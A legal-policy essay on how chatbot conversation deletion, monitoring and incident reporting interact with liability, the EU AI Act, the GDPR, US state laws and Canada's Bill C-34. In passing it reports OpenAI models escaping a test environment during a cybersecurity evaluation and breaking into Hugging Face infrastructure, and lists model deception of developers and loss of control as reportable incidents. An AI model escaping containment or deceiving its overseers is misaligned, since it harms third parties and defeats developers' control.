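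The argument is weaker against the second claim. After the Raine and Garcia lawsuits, no chatbot company can plausibly say it didn't know its product might respond badly to a suicidal teenager. A plaintiff could also ask why the company chose not to look. If internal emails showed that executives wanted an enclave mainly to avoid lawsuits, a court might treat their ignorance as deliberate. Meta would have a strong answer, because it has offered encrypted messaging for years and its users have good reasons to want privacy.

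What the company knew about one conversation matters little to a claim of defective design. A carmaker can be liable for faulty brakes without knowing that a particular car was about to crash. The hard part is connecting the design to the injury. Suppose tests find that the model wrongly approves combining ibuprofen with warfarin 3% of the time. That may be good evidence of a defect, but by itself it leaves a 97% chance that the woman on warfarin who asked Incognito Chat about ibuprofen got the right answer.

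The fact that she took the tablets makes it more likely that she got a wrong answer. If nine in ten people would take them after a wrong answer and one in ten would after a right one, the probability that she got a wrong answer rises to about 22%. A plaintiff in a civil case generally has to show that her account is more likely than not, so she would need more evidence. She can testify about what she read if she recovers, but if she dies, her family can't supply that testimony. In a design case, the loss of the transcript therefore protects the company more than the company's lack of knowledge does.

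Losing the transcript can also hurt the company. If she had taken a screenshot of one dangerous reply, Meta would have no complete record to answer it with. OpenAI can point to more than 100 places where ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help, but Meta couldn't do the same for an Incognito Chat, even if its assistant had given that advice just as often.

### When monitoring becomes evidence

The Raine complaint uses word counts partly as evidence of what OpenAI knew. PPC Land describes them as figures that OpenAI's own systems had documented, and reports that despite this monitoring, no safeguard ended the conversations or redirected Adam to human help. Anyone with the transcript could count the words, so the totals don't prove that an employee knew about him. Flags and review notes would come much closer to proving it, but a company has those only if it monitors conversations.

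That gives companies a reason to monitor less. Suppose two chatbot companies each have 1,000 users in serious danger. The first company's classifiers flag all of them, and its staff get help to 900 but mishandle the other 100. The second company doesn't monitor, and none of its 1,000 users get help. The first company has done far more good, but it has also created 100 files that a plaintiff could use to show it knew about the danger, while the second company has none. Christakis and Swire point out that lawyers have long recognized a similar problem with websites that host other people's posts, where legal protection can depend on not knowing about illegal material.

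Companies also have an incentive to monitor conversations. As monitoring becomes normal in the industry, a company that does none will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. Journalists and legislators may also punish it long before a court does.

Improvements to a product can create the same kind of evidence as monitoring. Morgan & Morgan says on its page that attorneys may examine when OpenAI identified particular dangers and when it introduced protections. If a company adds a safeguard in September, plaintiffs can ask why it wasn't there in April. To avoid discouraging repairs, American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence. But that rule wouldn't cover a flag that a classifier raised before someone died.

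Legislators could extend similar protection to monitoring done in good faith, but families would then lose some of the best evidence that a company had ignored a warning. It seems better to require every provider to keep certain safety records, so that a company could no longer improve its position in court by not having them.

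## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged and reported

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require companies that make or use "high-risk" AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, and the makers will also have to report serious incidents. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and will probably not cover most general chatbots. The companies behind the most capable models already have a separate duty to report incidents. All of these companies must also follow the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which limits how long they can keep information about people.

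### The duties for high-risk systems

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. A system can also be high-risk under Annex I, which covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The table lists the main duties on logs and incidents.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | For how long, or by when |
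|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider | Design the system so that it can record events automatically | Throughout the system's lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep those logs, "to the extent" they are under its control | At least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer | Keep the logs that are under its own control | At least six months |
| 72 | The provider | Collect and analyze data on how the system performs after its sale | Throughout the system's lifetime |
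| 73 | The provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Within 2, 10 or 15 days |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is about six times as long as OpenAI normally keeps a temporary chat. Logs must be kept longer if the system's purpose requires it, but other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can override the minimum. A provider that fails to keep its logs risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

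National authorities can demand the logs from the provider under Article 21, but the Act gives no such right to people harmed by the system. They can complain to an authority, and if a system listed in Annex III contributed to a decision that significantly affects them, they can ask the deployer to explain its role in the decision.

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must have happened. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses, so a provider that catches a dangerous answer just before anyone acts on it does not have to report it.

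Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider (or in some cases the deployer) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, which the provider must report even if it only suspects a link. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of people's rights across several EU countries. A provider that doesn't yet know everything can send an incomplete report first.

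The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This protects evidence only briefly, because the provider does not need the authorities' permission and could change the system the day after notifying them.

The rule also doesn't cover routine deletion. If a company automatically deletes logs after six months and an incident is discovered in the fifth, some of the evidence could be deleted during the investigation. A careful company would suspend deletion as soon as it learned of the incident.

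### When the duties start

Most of these rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will apply to systems that are high-risk under Annex III from December 2, 2027, and to those that are high-risk under Annex I from August 2, 2028.

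The 2027 and 2028 dates seem to apply to incident reports too, although the amendment did not directly postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter from the postponed articles. The postponed part of the Act includes Articles 12, 19 and 26, as well as Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, no provider has a high-risk system whose incidents it could report. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reports, but a widely used online edition of the Act still gives August 2, 2026.

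If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once the provider significantly changes its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The date of the first sale counts, so a company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and go on selling the same version for years without keeping any logs under the Act. That may be difficult for a tool built on a language model, because model suppliers retire old versions, and moving to a new model might well count as a significant change.

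The Commission, the EU's executive, is also late with its guidance. Its guidance on incident reporting was due by August 2, 2025, but it didn't open a consultation on a draft until September 26, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Latvijas Banka still listed the text as a draft in August 2026. Guidance and a template for the monitoring required by Article 72 are due by September 2, 2027, which would give providers three months to use them.

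### Whether a log must contain the transcript

The EU AI Act doesn't expressly require logs to contain the text of a conversation. Article 12 defines logs as records of "events", which could include a time, a model version or an error code. The logs have to help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its daily operation.

The Act lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as a system that searches for faces in a crowd. Such a system must be able to log when each use started and ended, which database it searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. The Act explicitly requires input data here, and only for matches, but has no such requirement for other systems. This is a good argument that their logs can leave out the text of conversations.

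However, when a system's only output is text, a log that leaves out the text may not help anyone identify a risk. If a tool for assessing students wrote insulting comments about students with disabilities, its log would show a series of normal, successful requests. A regulator could reasonably argue that such a log doesn't provide the "level of traceability" that Article 12 requires for that system's purpose.

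The answer therefore probably depends on the system. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 12, and these should eventually help. So far it has concentrated on which systems are high-risk. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026) reports that more guidance on the duties themselves will come later. Until then, providers have to decide what to record, and a company that finds transcripts risky to keep has a respectable legal argument for keeping only metadata.

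### A hiring tool built on a model bought under zero data retention

Suppose an employer in Lyon ranks job applicants with a tool made by a small software firm. The tool sends each CV with a prompt to a large language model, which the firm buys access to under zero data retention (ZDR). The firm first sold the tool in January 2028, so the rules apply. The tool ranks a 52-year-old applicant near the bottom, and she suspects that her age counted against her.

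Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under Annex III. The Act has an exception for systems that don't pose a significant risk. The exception might cover software that only converts CVs into a standard format, but it doesn't cover software that evaluates individual applicants by ranking them.

| Company | Role under the Act | What it must keep | What it would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model company | Supplier of a general-purpose model | Documentation of the model, but no logs of the hiring tool | No prompts or replies, because of ZDR |
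| The software firm | Provider of the high-risk system | Logs under its control for at least six months, and technical documentation for ten years | Whatever it designed the tool to record |
| The employer | Deployer | Logs under its control for at least six months | The CVs, its own hiring decisions, and any logs that the tool stores on its systems |

The zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement doesn't break the law, because the Act makes the software firm and the employer responsible for keeping logs. But if the firm wants a record of the model's replies, it has to save them itself.

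The software firm also needs information that only the model company has, such as when the model changed. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply with the Act. Since the July amendments, authorities can fine companies that fail to do this. The agreement could, for example, require the model company to label every reply with the exact model version, without revealing anything about any applicant.

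The words "under their control" could make it hard for the applicant to find out who has the logs. If the tool runs on the software firm's servers, the firm controls the logs and the employer may have none. The reverse may be true if it runs on the employer's servers. The applicant can't tell which arrangement the companies chose, and each might refer her to the other. But the firm must design the system so that it can produce logs, regardless of who controls them, so it can't excuse itself by building a tool that records nothing.

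A minimal log might show that the tool processed her application at 10:42 on March 3, used a certain model version and gave her a score of 31 out of 100. That would prove she was ranked low, but not why. A better log would also include the prompt and the model's written assessment. With the CV, the prompt and the same model version, an investigator could change her date of birth, run the application several hundred times with each date and compare the scores. The employer probably has the CV anyway, so the investigation depends mostly on whether the software firm kept the prompt and the assessment.

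If the tool did discriminate by age, this could be a serious incident, because EU law protects people from age discrimination at work. The software firm would normally have 15 days to report it, or two days if the tool had discriminated against applicants in enough countries to make it a widespread infringement. The firm can't examine the model's parameters or training data, so it might have to report the cause as uncertain. Dehghantanha and Homayoun associate Article 73 reports with this kind of partial access, where an investigator can usually say only which causes are more or less probable.

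If the applicant first hears in November that the tool rejected nearly everyone over 50, the software firm may lawfully have deleted its March logs in September.

The employer could have more trouble if it skipped the hiring tool and pasted CVs into a general chatbot. DLA Piper (2026) explains that an organization that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose may itself become the provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties, including logging, monitoring and incident reporting. If a recruiter did this in a temporary chat, perhaps to protect applicants' privacy, the employer would have nothing to show an authority after the chat closed.

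### When a general chatbot could be high-risk

Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising, contracts and technical documents. Using a chatbot for something important doesn't by itself make it high-risk. Most general chatbots aren't sold as tools for hiring or policing, so people usually assume the high-risk rules don't cover them.

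The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, make that assumption less safe. Under the draft, if a provider presents its system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service won't necessarily help. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that "merely asserting" an exclusion is insufficient when the overall presentation promotes high-risk uses. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* suggests that providers of general-purpose systems may want to revisit their sales materials and terms.

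Systems intended to influence elections are high-risk, but according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the draft excludes general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against that use. One example is a chatbot that clearly refuses to help influence elections.

The draft could extend the logging duty to disappearing chats. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot for any task and lets it rank job applicants. If the whole system counted as high-risk, the duty to keep logs for six months might also cover its temporary chats, including those about health. The company could probably still delete the text after 30 days and keep only metadata for the remaining five months, since a log needn't always contain the transcript. An easier option would be to train the chatbot to refuse to rank applicants.

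These guidelines aren't final. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission had extended the consultation to July 23 and was aiming to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version would only explain how the Commission interprets the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree.

One new rule already covers ordinary chatbots. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards and never intended that use. The safeguards have to correct "observed or reported misuse". A provider that can't see what its users do would have to rely on reports and on software that blocks such requests automatically. The amendment's introduction lists abuse detection among the suggested safeguards,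 but the text doesn't require providers to store conversations.

### A health question in a disappearing chat

Suppose the woman who takes warfarin lives in Spain and ends up in the hospital because a consumer chatbot gave her a wrong answer about ibuprofen in a disappearing conversation.

Nobody had a duty under the AI Act to keep the conversation, whether she used a temporary chat that the company could read or one that an enclave erased. Annex III covers some uses of AI in health, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency and deciding who qualifies for public healthcare, but not general questions about medicines. She isn't a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The company is a provider, but its system normally isn't high-risk, so Articles 12 and 19 don't apply.

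The result could change if the company marketed its chatbot for diagnosis or treatment, because the software might then be a medical device. From August 2028, such a device could be high-risk under Annex I, and its provider would then have to keep logs. Even then, she might not benefit from Article 73, because it limits reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. It does so because the EU's medical device rules have their own system for reporting injuries and deaths.

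If the draft guidelines did make the chatbot high-risk under Annex III, a company offering temporary chats could satisfy Article 19 by keeping some logs for six months, and investigators who arrived within 30 days might also find the text. A company using an enclave could argue that it doesn't control anything the enclave has erased. That argument looks weaker against Article 12, because the company chose a design that records almost nothing about individual conversations. The company's best answer would be that records of errors and software versions are enough for the system's purpose. A regulator might well reject this for a product that answers questions about medicines, but no authority has had to decide it yet.

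Incident reporting is also weak in this case because the provider's deadline starts when it becomes aware of the incident, and the company behind a sealed chat is unlikely to become aware unless the woman tells it. If she does, the company can't use the missing transcript as an excuse. It would have to use her account, her medical records and its own tests of the model to decide whether a link was reasonably likely.

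She might do better under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If she can show that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. However, the company only has to disclose evidence it has. It's unclear whether a court would also presume a defect if the company had designed its service to keep no evidence.

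### Incident duties for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models that these products run on. A model has "systemic risk" if it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm, and the Act presumes this when its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

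Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The article requires the developers of these models to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission has published a reporting template and says that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

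The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out reporting deadlines and how long to keep records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Companies that follow it send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, including harm to mental health. They then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They keep the documentation for at least five years, compared with a minimum of six months for logs of high-risk systems.

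Under the Code, an incident report should include much of what investigators need. It should describe the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. It should also include a root cause analysis covering the replies that contributed to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any failure of the safeguards. If the company doesn't have some of this information yet, it says so in the report.

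That last allowance means a company can probably meet the formal duty for chats it can't read. Suppose the woman in Spain dies, and her daughter tells the company about a screenshot she saw on her mother's phone. The company could report the death within ten days, name the model, test it with similar questions and write that the conversation is unavailable. The AI Office would then have a report without the conversation it would most want to examine. The Code also suggests looking for incidents in police reports, news coverage, social media and incident databases, none of which requires access to chats.

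A company that makes itself unable to notice incidents is arguably failing to keep track of them, as Article 55 requires. The company could reply that neither the Act nor the Code demands access to every conversation, and that the Code gives privacy-preserving logging as one possible way to monitor a model. It could also look for similar failures in its services that aren't sealed. The company seems to have the better argument, especially if it tests the model thoroughly and makes reporting easy. Meta, which runs Incognito Chat, declined to sign the Code in 2025. It would still have to comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

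Even a company that knows about the woman's death might doubt that it has to report it. The definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person, but Article 55 is part of a set of rules about large-scale risks, and most people wouldn't count one wrong answer about a painkiller as one. The scope is uncertain for much bigger incidents too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required it to do so, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

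OpenAI was also well placed to report that incident, because it happened during the company's own test and involved no user's private conversation. A few weeks later, Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

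The July amendments gave the AI Office another way to obtain evidence. The Office itself supervises most products made by the same company as the model they run on, as ChatGPT is by OpenAI. Under the new Article 75a, it can order the company to retain any data the Office considers necessary to check compliance with the Act. Like the preservation order in the copyright case, such an order can't recover deleted chats, but it doesn't require a lawsuit. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a family couldn't count on getting a transcript for its own lawsuit this way.

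### Whether the AI Act and the GDPR conflict

The AI Act requires some companies to keep records, while the GDPR requires them to delete personal data, so the two laws can look contradictory. Under the GDPR's data minimization rule, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a specific purpose. Under the storage limitation rule, it may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. People can also ask a company to erase their data. Health data has extra protection, and a company may use it only if it has one of a short list of justifications.

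The AI Act states that it doesn't affect the GDPR, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR lets a company keep data, and refuse to erase it, when the company needs it to comply with a legal obligation. A similar exception covers data needed to bring or defend a legal claim.

In the hiring example, the applicant might ask the software firm in April to erase everything about her. The firm could refuse to erase any logs that the AI Act requires it to keep, and delete the rest, so the two laws don't conflict over whether those logs should exist.

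The AI Act and the GDPR are harder to reconcile on what the log should contain. If Article 12 requires a firm that uses AI to assess applicants to save the prompt and reply, the firm has a clear legal basis for keeping them. If metadata would be enough, the firm needs another justification for storing a detailed assessment of every applicant. Because the AI Act is vague about which applies, the firm could break that law by saving too little or the GDPR by saving too much. Clear guidance from the Commission on the contents of logs would remove most of the problem.

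Privacy and record-keeping conflict more directly when a company tests for bias. To find out whether its tool treats ethnic groups differently, the software firm may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR normally protects strictly. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the July amendments added, allows this under tight conditions, including that the firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias. Deletion protects applicants from later misuse, but it could remove some of the best evidence for an applicant whom the tool had treated unfairly. If she had sued by then, the firm would probably have to keep the data relevant to her claim.

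The AI Act and the GDPR don't conflict in the warfarin example, because the AI Act doesn't require the company to keep anything. The GDPR therefore favors deletion. A company that wanted to store every medical conversation for years in case one led to an injury would struggle to justify it. The exception for legal claims is unlikely to cover millions of conversations when only a handful will ever matter to a court. The GDPR also doesn't require a company to identify users just to answer their requests for data, which suits a service with anonymous tokens like WhatsApp's.

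The GDPR can also help someone get evidence. If the woman used a temporary chat, she can ask the company for a copy of her data. The company normally has a month to answer, and by then it may have deleted the chat under its usual 30-day policy. She should therefore also ask it to restrict its use of the data under Article 18, which requires a company to keep data it no longer needs if the person needs it for a legal claim. Few people in hospital would know to ask for this, but it costs nothing and doesn't require a court.

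Her family might not have these rights if she died, because the GDPR doesn't apply to dead people's data. Each EU country can set its own rules for that data. In Italy, relatives with a good family reason can generally ask for it, unless the dead person validly prohibited this. In a country without such a law, the family would need to persuade the company or a court before the 30 days ran out.

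## Record-keeping and reporting rules in the United States and Canada

A chatbot company in the United States can generally delete a conversation at any time, unless it expects a lawsuit or has received a legal demand. California and New York have passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but neither state requires companies to keep users' messages or the chatbot's replies. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's government proposed a law that deals mainly with preventing harm and contacting the police and barely addresses keeping conversations. The table shows the status of these measures in early December 2026.

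| Measure | Status | Must a company keep conversations? | What must it report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | "Critical safety incidents", within 15 days |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | No | A yearly count of referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | No | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours |
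| Canada's Bill C-34 | Before a parliamentary committee | Not expressly | Its criteria for contacting the police, if it has any, and how often it did so |

No American law in force seems to set a general retention period for consumers' chatbot conversations.

### Catastrophes, but not single deaths

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both apply to developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In California, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if people are in imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

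Few incidents qualify. One kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this threshold is high, at about fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The others are theft of a model or loss of control over one, when either leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

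None of the deaths that have led to lawsuits against chatbot companies clearly fits the criteria. Eight people died at Tumbler Ridge, far fewer than fifty. "Loss of control" more naturally describes a model acting on its own, though someone could argue that a chatbot that coaches a killer is also out of its developer's control.

Even a report that qualifies can be very short. The codified text at Counsel Stack requires the date, the reasons the event counts as an incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't require prompts, replies or logs. The public can't request the reports, so the AI Incident Database couldn't use them to fill its gaps. According to CalMatters (2025), the reports go to the governor and the legislature, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the state will publish a summary report starting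 in 2027.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments bring the act closer to California's law. For investigators, the main difference between the two laws is the reporting deadline. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

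The RAISE Act's one retention period requires a developer that redacts a safety document before publishing it to keep the unredacted information for five years. The act doesn't require the developer to keep any conversations, even those that contributed to a catastrophe.

If a terrorist used a sealed chatbot to help make a weapon, the developer might first hear about it from the police. The developer could then comply fully with the act by filing a report within 72 hours that said it had no record of the conversation.

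The act lets New York's Department of Financial Services, which will run the system, consider additional reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". That could cover any logs a developer still had after an incident. It is less clear whether a power over reporting would let the department require developers to keep logs beforehand.

Only New York's attorney general can sue under the RAISE Act, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the law could change again because the Trump administration wants one federal law to replace separate state rules.

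### Counting crisis referrals

SB 243 is much closer to the facts of the lawsuits over suicides. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from encouraging suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the operator's protocols. It can't include users' identities or other personal information.

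A company can produce that number without keeping any conversations, since its software only needs to count each referral as it happens. Even an enclave could probably do this. But a report of 40,000 referrals could mean that many of the company's users were in distress or that its classifier mistakes song lyrics for distress. The count also leaves out the people the classifier missed, whom an investigator would most want to find.

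SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user whose chatbot encouraged her to hurt herself would have a legal claim, but the law doesn't require the company to keep the conversation she would need to prove it.

Proposals in Congress have mostly dealt with problems other than record-keeping. The GUARD Act, which a group of senators introduced in October 2025, would require age checks and keep minors from using AI companions. As introduced, it set no period for keeping conversations.

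A federal law on child sexual abuse material comes closer. When an online service reports suspected material to the national clearinghouse, it must preserve the contents of the report for a year. This requirement would cover any part of a chat that the company included in its report, but not a conversation about suicide or medicines.

### When a company has to stop deleting

Under a more general rule, American courts require anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence. A company that deletes records automatically usually has to stop doing so for the records in question.

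Suppose the woman who took ibuprofen with warfarin used a temporary chat, and her lawyer writes to the company on day 12, identifying her account and saying she plans to sue over the advice. The company should then save the chat, because it has good reason to expect a lawsuit. If the lawyer writes on day 45 instead, the company has probably already deleted the chat, and it did nothing wrong by following its normal schedule.

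Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers cases in U.S. federal court where a party loses electronic evidence it should have preserved. If the loss hurts the other side and nothing can replace the evidence, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The rule doesn't apply to evidence lost before the duty to preserve it began.

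Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours, and during a lawsuit over its app store, the company left employees to decide which ones to save. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve evidence, and he later told jurors they could infer that the deleted messages would have hurt Google's case. He could give that instruction because the suit was already under way when Google deleted them.

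A company's duty to preserve records isn't triggered just because it can reasonably expect some of its millions of users to sue it someday. Otherwise every large company would have to keep all its records forever. In a 2005 case about the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, the US Supreme Court observed that retention policies are common and that businesses adopt them partly to keep information from others, including the government. Telling staff to follow a valid policy is ordinarily lawful.

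The duty also covers only existing evidence, so it doesn't normally require a company to start making records, although a 2007 case makes that limit less clear. A federal magistrate judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-search site that film studios were suing, to begin saving data about visitors' requests. Until then the data had existed only briefly in the servers' working memory. The judge didn't punish the site for the data it had already lost.

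That reasoning could extend to zero data retention, but a court would still have to issue an order before the conversation. It would be much harder to apply to an enclave, because the operator can't read the text. The preservation order in the *New York Times* case was easier to carry out because OpenAI already stored the chats.

The Stored Communications Act gives police and prosecutors, but not families, a faster option. Without going to a judge, they can ask a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and renew the request once, while they seek a court order. However, the judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits wrote that OpenAI hadn't shown the act applies to ChatGPT, so a chatbot company might dispute whether such a request binds it.

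### Why brokers have to keep their messages

Financial firms must keep certain records even if nobody has threatened to sue. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years. Investment advisers must generally keep specified kinds of messages for five years. Regulators can inspect these records even if no customer has complained.

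In April 2024 the investment adviser Senvest Management agreed to pay a $6.5 million penalty after its staff discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps that the firm didn't record. At least three senior officers had set their phones to delete messages automatically after 30 days, the same period OpenAI may keep a temporary chat. Automatic deletion is an ordinary privacy setting, but it contributed to a violation here because these were business messages.

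The rule's wording predates chatbots but can cover them. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, has said firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system writes them. If a broker's chatbot recommends a bond to a customer, the firm should therefore keep the exchange. It can't rely on its AI supplier for a copy if their contract requires zero data retention. An employee's private questions to a chatbot are harder to classify, because she may not be communicating with anyone. If she pastes the answer into an email to a client, the firm has to keep the email, but perhaps not her prompt.

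As a result, a brokerage has to keep a record of its chatbot's bad advice about a bond for three years, while a consumer chatbot's bad advice about ibuprofen can disappear immediately. Applying the brokers' rule to every chatbot would close this gap, but the two situations differ in important ways.

A broker has chosen a regulated job that involves other people's money, and she knows the firm records her business messages. The rule still lets her text her sister about a divorce without keeping a copy. If the law required every chatbot to keep everything, someone asking a chatbot about a divorce would have no separate private channel. The record would mostly concern the user's own life, even though the rule would be meant to supervise the company.

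Professional records also usually have some protection. Doctors keep notes of the advice they give, but they owe their patients confidentiality. Chatbot conversations lack that protection, and a large store of them would attract new kinds of demands for user data. Christakis describes the "reverse-prompt warrant", which requires a company to identify everyone who entered a particular prompt. If the law made companies keep all conversations for three years, a woman who had once asked about abortion pills could be identified this way without having been suspected of anything.

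A legislature could require companies to keep a chatbot's replies but not users' questions. This would protect users less than it seems to, since a reply beginning "Because you take warfarin" still reveals the user's illness. A retention duty seems easier to justify for a pharmacy that offers its customers a chatbot, because the pharmacy already keeps health records under confidentiality rules and its customers know they are dealing with a professional business.

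### Canada's bill after Tumbler Ridge

On June 10, 2026, four months after the shooting, Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, introduced the Safe Social Media Act, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and regulate chatbots as well as social media. It would cover chatbots that people *could* use to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, so general services such as ChatGPT would probably qualify if they had enough users.

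The commission would have to issue guidelines on when companies "should notify" the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. OpenAI's rule in June 2025 required the risk to be imminent and credible. The bill does not require the risk to be imminent, so employees debating the Tumbler Ridge messages would have had a much stronger reason to call the police under its wording.

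They still might not have had a duty to do so, because the bill calls for guidelines rather than a binding rule. It also states that companies don't have to search proactively for harmful content. A company whose chatbot runs in an enclave would have no harmful content to refer unless a user reported it.

If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, the bill requires the chatbot service to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. Software in an enclave could do this without showing the conversation to anyone. The message might help a frightened teenager, but someone determined to attack a school could ignore it, and no one else would know.

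Companies would also have to publish a digital safety plan that includes their criteria, "if any", for contacting the police and the number of times they did so. Geist argued for this kind of transparency after the shooting. However, the bill doesn't expressly require companies to report some of the most useful figures, including how many referrals turned out to be mistaken and how many cases their staff considered but did not refer.

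Under the bill, a social network that removes a public post for inciting violence or promoting terrorism must keep the post and related data for a year. It must then destroy anything it wouldn't normally keep, unless a court order or police demand requires otherwise. Chatbot companies have no equivalent duty, so a company could delete a private conversation in which its chatbot helped someone plan an attack, even if a social network had to keep that person's public call for it.

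Extending the one-year rule to conversations that lead a company to ban someone for violence would be a fairly modest change. It would have covered the eight months between OpenAI's flag and the shooting. Companies would also keep some innocent people's chats, such as a novelist's, but far fewer than under a rule for everyone, and they would have to destroy those chats after a year. The rule still wouldn't cover conversations in an enclave, because the operator wouldn't know whom to ban.

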